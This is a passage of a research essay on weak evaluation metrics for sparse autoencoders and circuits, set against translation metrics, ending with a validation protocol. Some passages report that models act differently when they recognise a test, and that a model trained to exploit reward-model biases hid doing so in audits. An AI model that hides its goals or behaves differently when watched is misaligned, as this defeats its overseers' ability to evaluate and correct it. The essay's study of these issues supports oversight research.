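The survey's measure of sufficiency is essentially what Wang and colleagues called faithfulness, on which their circuit scored 87%. Its completeness, unlike theirs, doesn't require the circuit and the model to respond alike to further ablations. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the components are ablated. The three Name Mover Heads would score only about 0.05 on necessity, although they normally write the answer. Low necessity can therefore mean that a component has a backup, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such redundancy makes strict necessity hard to achieve.

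The framework would make it harder for researchers to report only their best score, and it requires them to compare the circuit with random sets of components of the same size. Barez and colleagues also point to a newer version of the faithfulness ratio that stays between 0 and 1. This makes extreme values easier to handle, but researchers still have to choose which ablation to use. They describe the framework as a starting point and admit that its thresholds may be arbitrary and that running every test could take too many resources for large studies.

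### Faithfulness and the six warning signs

The clearest warning sign is that faithfulness scores depend on implementation details, so the same circuit can score above 100% or below 0%. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark makes scores comparable by fixing the procedure, as SacreBLEU did for translation, but this doesn't show that the procedure is right. Researchers have also validated the scores on very few circuits with a known true structure. The leading methods now differ by margins too small to interpret.

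Some circuit-finding methods directly optimise how well the circuit preserves the model's output. This hasn't given them a clear advantage on the benchmark, but it makes their faithfulness scores weaker as independent evidence. Random circuits score badly, which is a strength of the metric, but Wang and colleagues' simplified circuit shows that an incomplete explanation can still score very well.

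The link between faithfulness scores and practical goals remains largely untested. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict errors, but one successful prediction can't show whether circuits with higher faithfulness generally lead to better predictions. To find out, researchers would have to make predictions from many circuits with different scores and check whether those from higher-scoring circuits came true more often.

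## What has reliance on these metrics cost interpretability research?

Weak scores do more damage when more people use them, and researchers who study sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use theirs constantly. In a review of SAE evaluation, van der Ben and colleagues found that most metrics in use are proxies such as reconstruction error, sparsity and recovered loss. Researchers rely mainly on automated explanation scores to judge whether latents are understandable. The review describes common practice but doesn't count papers, so it has no figure comparable to the 98.8% of translation papers found to use BLEU.

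Papers that introduce new kinds of SAE also rely on these metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists the papers that introduced three leading designs (Gated, TopK and JumpReLU) among those that evaluated SAEs with proxies like reconstruction loss.

Even critics of the usual scores report them. When van der Ben and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Apertus-8B, they described the quality of each one by its reconstruction error, recovered loss and sparsity. Their standard SAE recovered 99.999% of the loss, compared with 99.83% for BatchTopK. But about 6% of the standard SAE's 65,536 latents, or roughly 4,080, were active at a time, compared with about 160 for BatchTopK. The activation vectors contain only 4,096 numbers, so an SAE with that many active latents should reconstruct them very well, and its score is weak evidence that it found any features.

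### New designs and probing

Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers published at least eight versions of the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the later versions were more useful for probing. An SAE probe takes a few latents as input instead of the raw activations. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

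In a test of SAEs of eight designs for Gemma-2-2B, probes trained on 16 latents at a time did slightly better on average with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. Reconstruction at a given sparsity had improved over the period in which these designs were introduced.

So the gains in reconstruction brought no detectable improvement on this task. Some of the work on new designs was still worthwhile. Matryoshka SAEs, the newest of the eight designs, made progress against feature absorption, but a field that accepted only better reconstruction would have rejected them.

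The most direct evidence of wasted effort comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose members had developed two of the eight designs. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and later wrote that it had made significant tactical errors and would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks than by tracking reconstruction and sparsity. The team made this judgment in hindsight, but it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

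### Late comparisons with simple methods

By February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could name only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task and two in which they had not. To run a larger test, they collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, using activations from Gemma-2-9B.

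A researcher who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test result will sometimes beat the ordinary methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing a method before looking at the test data. They tried every method, picked the one with the best AUC on separate validation data, and only then measured its AUC on the test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options to see whether adding them helped.

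Having an SAE probe as an extra option can lower test performance. Suppose the best ordinary probe has an AUC of 0.90 on both the validation and the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. Someone choosing between them by validation AUC would pick the SAE probe and get a test AUC of 0.88 instead of 0.90.

With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, since an SAE loses some information. They thought SAEs would help when data was poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They therefore tried four harder conditions:

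| Condition | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from SAE probes |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Test prompts in another language or altered in other ways | Often worse than logistic regression |

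One latent shows how an SAE probe can fail on changed inputs. It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the prompts were in French. The latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A reader of its description, "mentions of living rooms", would not have expected that.

The choice of baseline could also make SAEs look better than they were. Ordinary probes usually read the activations at a prompt's last token. SAE probes that did the same beat them on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that could use every token beat them on 19.6%, but had more text to work with. When Kantamneni and colleagues built an ordinary probe that could also use every token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. They ran this test on a sample of 60 datasets, so the drop reflects a change in only about half a dozen.

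Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels had wanted SAEs to outperform baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they repeatedly found a promising result for SAEs, then saw the advantage disappear when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

Results for steering were similar. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared SAEs with prompting and other simple ways to make a model write about a chosen concept. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and prompting worked best.

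### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported their own negative results on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained probes on 4,046 examples that included four jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with two new jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

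An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE latent couldn't even fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations. This probe too did significantly worse on the new examples, so the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. Reconstruction error can't detect this kind of loss because it measures how much of the activations is missing, not whether the missing part matters.

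The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Before training any probes, the team had used SAEs to find and remove accidental differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end of prompts. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have relied on the brackets.

The team decided to give basic SAE research lower priority. It didn't think the probing results alone justified this, but other groups had reported SAE failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. It argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers should not have found it so hard to show SAEs beating simple methods. It still considered SAEs useful for some purposes, and advised researchers still working on them to spend much less time improving reconstruction at a given sparsity.

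Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that probing doesn't test how good an SAE is. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe on a few of its latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. One reason, according to a reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post, is that a task may depend on many small features, which a probe limited to 16 latents can't combine. Another is that the model may not represent the concept at the layer under study, in which case an ordinary probe can still predict the answer by combining weakly related information.

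This objection weakens the case that current SAEs fail to find real features. It is a much weaker defense of SAEs as tools for detecting harmful requests, because a simpler method that used less compute worked better.

### Confidence in safety uses

A safety team that trusted good SAE scores might build a monitor that misses dangerous requests. The results on harmful intent show this risk, as does the earlier finding that some latents with excellent explanation scores respond to only half of the relevant texts. Descriptions can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

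None of these studies describes a company that relied on such a monitor and let something dangerous through. The evidence shows that high confidence in SAEs would have been misplaced, but any claim that it has caused harm is still a guess.

A more likely harm is that researchers neglected simpler tools. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked and expected them to have many practical uses in monitoring leading models cheaply. Researchers had known about linear probes for years, and more of them might have tried monitoring models this way sooner if papers on SAEs had routinely included a comparison with probes.

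### Judging interpretability by proxy tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda announced that the Google DeepMind team had adopted what it called pragmatic interpretability. Fully reverse-engineering neural networks was no longer its main aim. The team proposed that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety and measure progress toward it with a proxy task, an objective test on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would change researchers' minds about how much progress they had made. The team also recommended trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and using complicated ones only if these fail.

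The team's main example involved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers found a direction in its activations linked to this recognition and subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The example had a specific task, an intervention and a measurable result. SAEs did no better at the task than ordinary steering, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for this purpose.

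Subtracting the direction could itself have caused some of the 8% if the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour. The team considered this unlikely but recommended checking for it.

Proxy tasks are also proxy metrics, so Goodhart's law applies to them too. The team gave the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a test but miss every careful lie. A task can also turn out to be easier than it looked. Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions, without any data labelled by gender. Few other methods seemed able to do this, but later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks still thinks that interpretability could solve harder problems of this kind, but he became less confident that his method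 would.

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues more broadly that a field which tries both to understand models and to raise a score will end up only raising the score. Studying a model's internals takes more time and equipment than studying only its outputs. If both groups of researchers have to compete on the same task, they will stop doing work that teaches people something about the model but doesn't win.

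The post's main example is natural language autoencoders, a method Anthropic published in May 2026 that translates a model's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic warned that the text can describe things that aren't in the activations, and that nobody can tell which part of the activations produced it. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that proxy tasks are to blame, because a monitor that invents a model's thoughts is also bad for safety, and a well-chosen task should expose it.

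The general worry is more convincing because it has a precedent. As AI conferences came to reward top scores, researchers published fewer studies of how efficiently methods learned from data. The Google DeepMind team partly accepted the argument, agreeing that undirected research sometimes leads to the most important discoveries and that some researchers should keep doing it, but it thought too many already were. It also counted tests of understanding as proxy tasks, such as predicting what an intervention will do before trying it.

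### What SAEs have been good for

Probing and steering start with a concept the researcher has already chosen, so SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found such a case in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the label 25% of the time. On the sentences where the vote and the label differed, the latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe.

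When researchers went back and examined the ordinary probe's mistakes, they found that it could also have led them to the bad labels. In another dataset, they could see from either an SAE latent or an ordinary probe that AI text usually ended with a full stop, while human text often ended with a space. Kantamneni and Engels still found the work considerably easier with SAEs, because public websites already had descriptions and examples for each latent. They also doubted that their simple method would work if the accidental pattern were only the second or third most important one.

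Auditing is a more demanding test of discovery. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. SAEs helped, but searching the training data for passages with related meanings also worked well. The data they searched included the documents used to instil the goal, which researchers might not have in a real audit.

Marks distinguishes two lessons from results like this. The task was less impressive evidence for SAEs than it had seemed, and interpretability in general may be less necessary than researchers thought. Only the first lesson counts specifically against SAEs. A better SAE metric would not have made searching the training data less effective.

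Defenders of interpretability also point to gains outside safety. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, notes that in 2013 researchers used a new way of visualising image classifiers to build a better one, and that later discoveries about how language models copy earlier text led to improved designs. He argues against dismissing a field too quickly, since neural networks once looked like a dead end. But none of his examples depends on SAEs, and he concedes that he can't yet point to a success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, the company fixed it without studying the model's internals.

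SAEs have had some success since then. Van der Ben and colleagues cite work that used SAEs to detect and correct emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. SAE latents also beat random directions at identifying attributes of clinical trials, though not clearly at predicting which trials would be completed. These results are useful, but they fall far short of the original hope that SAEs would list everything a model represents.

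The field has not agreed on a replacement for that hope. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues treats pragmatic interpretability as one of six approaches, alongside the ambition of complete understanding.

### What better metrics might have changed

About sixteen months passed between the first of the eight SAE designs and the test on 113 datasets. Reliance on reconstruction scores probably lengthened this delay, because researchers could publish visible progress without testing SAEs on anything else. But this reliance can't explain the whole delay, because Kantamneni and colleagues used large collections of SAEs that other groups had released only in 2024. A similar test in 2023 would have required them to train the SAEs themselves.

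Nobody can measure what interpretability researchers would have achieved with better metrics, because no comparable field started with the same people and ideas but used different metrics. The researchers who improved reconstruction might have fixed feature absorption sooner, moved to linear probes, or chosen another method that also failed. Counting the papers and computing time spent on SAEs would show only how much work went into them, and some of that work produced the tools that researchers later used to show the metrics were weak.

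A different metric could also have misled researchers. If they had judged SAEs by probing performance from the beginning, they might have abandoned the method within a year. That would have saved a great deal of work if SAEs are a dead end. But if Marks is right that even a perfect SAE could lose to an ordinary probe, they would have abandoned SAEs for failing a test that a good SAE doesn't need to pass.

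## Which checks would expose a weak metric sooner?

Researchers could have run most of the checks that exposed weaknesses in BLEU, FID and the scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) years before they did. Translation researchers now test their metrics every year, using people who can judge a translation directly. Interpretability researchers can copy only part of this routine because it depends on those direct judgments, so they also need other checks.

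### The yearly test of translation metrics

Each year, WMT compares metrics with human judgments of translations from that year's systems. Metric developers don't see the judgments beforehand. The systems have to be new because a metric can do well on old ones and fail on newer ones, as MoverScore did in summarization. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues tested 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems per pair.

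Annotators mark the errors in each translation. Under one procedure, a minor error usually subtracts one point and a major error five, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error gets −7. Under another, annotators choose a rating from 0 to 100 themselves after marking the errors.

To test how well a metric compares whole systems, the organisers calculate soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems A and B, they test whether A is better, once with the human scores and once with the metric's. Each test gives a p-value, which is near 0 if A is clearly better, near 1 if B is clearly better, and 0.5 if the scores favour neither. Then

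soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Suppose people clearly prefer A (p = 0.02). A metric that also scores A higher, but less clearly (p = 0.10), gets 0.92 for this pair. One that can't separate the systems (p = 0.50) gets 0.52, and one that clearly scores B higher (p = 0.95) gets 0.07.

Among BLEU's successors, YiSi-1 and BERTScore use a language model's activations to compare the meaning of a translation with that of the reference. COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings from earlier WMT rounds. Others, such as GEMBA, prompt a large language model to score the translation.

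In 2022, metrics trained on human ratings agreed with expert annotators much better than BLEU did, and the organisers put the advice "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their report. The 2025 results were less tidy. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations:

| Metric | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
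| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi-22 (no reference) | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Language models were the best metrics for judging whole systems, but older reference-based metrics did better on single segments. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by the segment result and could not fully explain it. They had chosen harder and longer texts, and more languages, than in earlier years. Access to a reference explains part of the gap. TASER, a metric based on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 0.499 on segments without a reference and 0.549 with one.

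BLEU did better than COMET-22 on both measures, but the advice to stop using BLEU still holds, because chrF takes just as little compute and did better than BLEU at both levels.

Metrics that depend on references also perform worse when the references are poor. In three language pairs, annotators ranked the professional human translation around the middle of the systems. The system-level scores of BLEU, chrF and similar metrics were about 0.15 lower on these pairs than on the five where the human translation came first. *REBEAL* (2026) argues more broadly that human references are no longer the best translations and that metrics do not detect this.

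### Sentinel metrics

Researchers design a sentinel metric to lack information it would need to do the job properly. If it scores well anyway, the test is too easy or rewards something irrelevant. In 2025, WMT used one sentinel that predicted a translation's quality from the original text alone, and another that used only the translation and so could not check whether the meaning was right.

The sentinel given only the original text scored 0.509 on whole systems, about what a metric with no information would get. The sentinel given only the translation scored 0.572 on systems and 0.494 on segments. It beat COMETKiwi-22, which compares the translation with the original, at both levels, and slightly beat GPT-4.1 on segments. Lavie and colleagues were satisfied that the sentinels ranked low, but these comparisons make the translation-only result less reassuring.

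A sentinel takes little extra work because it goes through the same test as the other metrics, but it can't show why a proper metric did badly. COMETKiwi-22, for example, might not use the original text, or it might use it and make other errors.

### Systems trained on the metric

A learned metric tends to overrate translation systems that were tuned on it. To measure this bias, Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level test with only the systems that had probably not been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

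COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU hardly changed (0.770 to 0.769), so COMET no longer looked worse than BLEU at ranking whole systems. The remaining systems may also have been easier to rank for other reasons, but most of the biggest gains were in variants of COMET, which developers are likely to train on. BLEU now has an advantage because few people optimise for it.

Lavie and colleagues advise developers never to evaluate a system with a metric used in any way to train it. Checking for this overlap requires only a second analysis of existing scores, provided that developers disclose which metrics they used in training. Papers on SAEs could apply the same check by separately reporting scores on the metrics that the SAEs were trained to optimize.

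### Challenge sets

An average over ordinary texts can hide a serious fault that rarely arises in them. A challenge set is a collection of examples designed to expose such faults. The 2025 challenge sets showed that metrics could give high scores to fluent translations unrelated to the original, and that many metrics had a systematic gender bias.

In 2026, the organisers ran this as a contest in three rounds (WMT, 2026). "Breakers" wrote difficult examples, which the organisers mixed into the main test data. The metric developers, called "Builders", scored all of it, and the Breakers then analysed the scores. This gives someone other than the metric's inventor a reason to look for its faults. Maksim Silchenko's entry, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, was a pre-registered audit, meaning he fixed his analysis plan in advance and couldn't choose the most striking result afterwards.

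Ordinary data sometimes contains cases that expose a weak metric. In 2025, several systems translated into Serbian using the Latin alphabet, although the task required Cyrillic, and annotators rated such translations near zero. The automatic scores that the organisers used to choose systems for human evaluation hadn't revealed the problem. Lavie and colleagues then tested how well each metric identified disastrous translations, using F1 with the best possible threshold. For Serbian, a second human annotator scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%.

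Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) attach a specific rule to each difficult example in their Last Translation Benchmark. In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Three leading systems used a Czech word for female nurses. A language model that makes this mistake as a translator may also miss it as a judge, but it can easily check the rule that the word must not imply women. The first version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, and another contributor reviewed each one.

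Writing such examples takes a lot of skilled work, and the results are a poor guide to typical performance. A metric can fail many of them and still rank systems well. An equivalent for explanation scores would be a set of near misses, such as passages about bread to test the description of a latent for citrus fruit.

### Errors in the human judgments

A metric can also look bad because the people are wrong. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three professional linguists annotate 600 English–Russian translations from WMT. They used two of the linguists as the standard and measured what share of the marked errors everyone else found:

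| Annotator | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Third professional linguist | 46.8% |
| WMT's own annotators | 12.3% |
| Best combination of language models | 60.3% |

Even professionals found fewer than half of one another's errors, and WMT's annotators found far fewer. A metric that detects real errors could therefore score worse because it disagrees with WMT's scores. The language models cost about a twentieth as much as expert annotation. Their result probably overstates their performance somewhat, because Popov and colleagues chose the design using the same 600 translations, although much of what they learned carried over to five other language pairs.

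WMT changed its human evaluation again in 2026, and annotators now compare several translations of the same text at once. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, entered a new task, identifying translations with no errors, before anyone had published much data from the new procedure. They chose a metric whose accuracy changed little when they moved the threshold between "error-free" and "contains errors". According to WMT (2026), the upload site compared entries with the output of a simple baseline, so developers could check that their files worked without learning anything about the human scores.

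Frequent changes like this make it hard to tune a metric to the test, but they make results from different years harder to compare. The organisers presented the 2026 findings in Budapest in October, under a title stating that compact open models are competitive quality evaluators. If that is right, researchers can get good automatic judgments without paying for the largest commercial models, which removes one of the remaining arguments for BLEU.

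### Null baselines and controls

Interpretability researchers can't ask an expert to mark the errors in a latent, but they can use a null baseline, which works like a sentinel, to check whether a metric gives low scores to things that deserve them. The baseline should randomise whatever the score is supposed to measure. For example, freezing an SAE's decoder can't test a score that uses only the encoder.

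Researchers could build a sentinel for explanation scores by giving the judge the passages with no description, or with the description of a different latent. If the judge could still pick out many of the passages that activate the original latent, perhaps because they resemble one another, the score would partly measure the passages rather than the description.

Readers can interpret a score better if it comes with its null value:

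adjusted score = (score − null) / (perfect − null)

In Chanin's audit, the trained SAE scored 0.88 on sae-probes and the random one scored 0.75. With a maximum of 1, the adjusted score is 0.13 / 0.25, or 0.52. The trained SAE covered only about half the distance from the random score to a perfect one.

A negative control keeps the method intact but gives it a task with nothing to find, such as Chanin's features that were too rare for the SAEs to learn. A positive control is a case that any good metric should rank first, such as his perfect SAE. Both controls revealed faults that random SAEs had not.

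A random SAE needs no training, so there is little excuse for omitting it. Positive controls are harder because researchers need to know what a perfect result would look like, which mostly limits these controls to artificial data. Passing all these tests rules out only gross failures.

### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin used the standard deviation of the scores from his five runs on one SAE to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

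If each score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 · s. With s known exactly, 95% of chance differences would be smaller than 1.96 times this. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the multiplier has to be larger. Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of runs) gives 2.776, so

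smallest reliable difference = 2.776 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 · s

For spurious correlation removal (SCR) with ten latents removed, s was 0.008:

2.776 × 1.414 × 0.008 ≈ 0.031

The SAE's average score was 0.174. If a new design scored 0.194 in a single run, the 11% gain could easily be chance, because with one run per SAE a gain must exceed about 0.03 to count as reliable. Averaging n runs for each SAE divides that threshold by √n, so five runs each would lower it to about 0.014, and the same gain of 0.020 would count as reliable.

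| Score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Explanation score | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.022 | 0.086 |

This covers only the noise from scoring. Retraining the same design also changes the result, so showing that one design is better requires several training runs of each. The 5% error rate also applies only to a single comparison. Ten equally good SAEs make 45 pairs, and about two would appear to differ reliably by chance.

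A reliable difference may also be too small to matter. In the 2025 translation data, a lead of 0.87 BLEU points had an 80% chance of being statistically significant on BLEU, but a lead had to reach 3.0 points to have an 80% chance of being confirmed by human scores. So even when five runs show a reliable difference, researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell whether it matters.

### Models with known circuits

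Researchers can test a method on a system they already understand. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common techniques from neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor that ran three old video games. They disabled one transistor at a time and found some whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong from running. A neuroscientist might have concluded that these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, but they carried out simple operations that had nothing to do with any particular game.

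Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, makes such tests possible for transformers. A researcher writes a short program in a language whose operations match what transformer layers can do, and Tracr converts it into a network's weights. Suppose the program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One layer marks each "x", and an attention head then averages the marks. Because the researcher knows what every part does, they can check whether a circuit-finding method identifies the right parts.

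Networks made this way are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable usually has its own direction, while trained networks seem to pack many features into the same space, so a method could succeed on every Tracr model and still fail on a trained model like GPT-2.

InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is meant to make the test more realistic by using networks trained to follow a known algorithm. During training, researchers copy a component's activation from one input to another and reward the network if its output changes as the algorithm's would. They also swap activations outside the intended circuit and penalise any effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks.

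The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark used a model of this kind, whose true circuit was known. Patching each connection separately gave the best faithfulness score but was the worst at recovering that circuit. Without the known circuit, researchers would have had no reason to doubt the method.

Both approaches are limited because researchers don't know which algorithm a normally trained network has learned, and a network forced to use a known algorithm may not work like ordinary ones. InterpBench also defines its true circuit by swapping activations, so it may favour methods that search for circuits the same way. Good results on several kinds of artificial model are therefore more convincing than a high score on one.

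### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a property in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. This tests whether interpretability tools help with a realistic job. It can also test a metric, because tools that score better on a good metric should help auditors find more.

In the best-known exercise, from 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal. They trained it on documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams investigating the model discovered this, and the fourth was the only one without access to its weights and training data.

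The exercise is weak evidence about any particular tool. It had one model and four teams, and the teams differed in skill as well as in methods. Auditors of a real model might also have no documents that describe its goal.

AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI agent does the auditing, so researchers can change its tools and keep everything else the same. Some tools that did well when tested alone didn't help the agent find more hidden behaviours, which scoring each tool separately would not have shown. The agent did best with tools that only query the model, without looking inside it.

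The results also confirm the doubt about realism. Models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. A tool's success at finding planted behaviours can therefore overstate how well it would find natural ones. Training dozens of models and auditing each one repeatedly also takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to run less demanding checks first.

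### Predicting a separate outcome

The most direct way to check whether a metric is useful is to test whether it predicts a separately measured outcome that people want. For explanations of a model, that outcome might be how accurately people predict the model's answers to new prompts after reading the explanations. Researchers should record what outcome they expect from the metric's scores before measuring it. They should also avoid using the same language model to calculate the score and judge the outcome, because the same errors could affect both and make them agree.

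Such a test needs more comparisons than researchers might expect. Suppose a metric picks the more useful of two explanations 65% of the time. In 20 independent comparisons, it would typically be right 13 times, but random guessing would do at least that well in 13% of experiments. In 100 comparisons, it would be right about 65 times, and random guessing would do at least that well in fewer than 0.2% of experiments.

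A poor result doesn't always mean the metric is invalid, as the weak link between explanation scores and steering showed. Researchers need to choose an outcome that the construct should influence, and explain why before they see the results.

### How thermometers improved without a standard

None of these checks gives interpretability researchers a true score to compare their metrics with. Scientists studying heat once had the same problem. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they built accurate thermometers without having one to begin with. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to measure its temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

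Early thermometers had no numbers, but the liquid rose when things felt hotter, which gave people a reason to trust them. People then used thermometers to correct their sense of touch. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermometer gives a single reading, so it was more reasonable to believe it than touch.

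To put numbers on a thermometer, researchers needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. But the boiling point varied with air pressure and the material of the container, so they had to find steadier conditions, such as measuring the temperature of the steam instead of the water. Thermometers with different liquids still disagreed at temperatures between the fixed points, and nobody could tell which was right.

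In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without answering that question by reasoning that two thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air. Later in the century, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used a theory to define temperature independently of any particular substance, and air thermometers needed only small corrections to match his definition.

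Regnault's test resembles scoring the same latent on several samples of passages and checking whether the scores agree. Simulation scores failed this test badly, and researchers could have discovered that without knowing what the latent represented. But checking for agreement can only rule out bad instruments. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity with a good theory behind it, and nobody knows whether the same is true of "interpretability". Researchers may need separate scores for clarity, completeness and faithfulness.

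### A protocol for a new interpretability metric

The checks below start with those that take the least work, so that a bad metric fails before anyone runs a test that takes more work. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. **State the use.** Write down what the metric should measure, whether it will compare single latents or whole methods, and how large a difference would matter in practice.

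2. **Run null baselines and controls.** Score a fully random method, one with only the relevant part randomised, and a task with nothing to find. Add a perfect case if possible. Publish these values beside every later score.

3. **Repeat the measurement.** Score the same object at least five times and publish the smallest reliable difference. Then change choices that shouldn't matter, such as the sample of passages or the batch size. If the ranking changes, fix the metric or restrict its use.

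4. **Test it on known answers.** Use several kinds of artificial data or models with known circuits, including some that break the metric's assumptions. Check that better methods get higher scores, including among methods that are nearly equal.

5. **Invite outsiders to break it.** Give other researchers time to write near misses and other difficult cases, and have them analyse the results.

6. **Predict a separate outcome.** Record the predictions in advance, use enough independent comparisons, and include a simple method such as a linear probe or a prompt. If the metric predicts nothing useful, don't use it to choose methods for practical work.

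7. **Keep training and evaluation apart.** Require papers to disclose whether a method was tuned on the metric, and judge tuned methods by a different one.

8. **Set a date for retesting.** A metric published in December 2026 could carry the date 1 December 2027, or an earlier one if a new kind of method appears first. The retest should repeat steps 2 to 6 on methods published since the last one. State in advance which results would retire the metric, such as a null baseline that matches real methods or a ranking of known cases no better than chance. If nobody has retested it by that date, papers can still report it for comparison with older work, but should stop using it as evidence that a new method is better.
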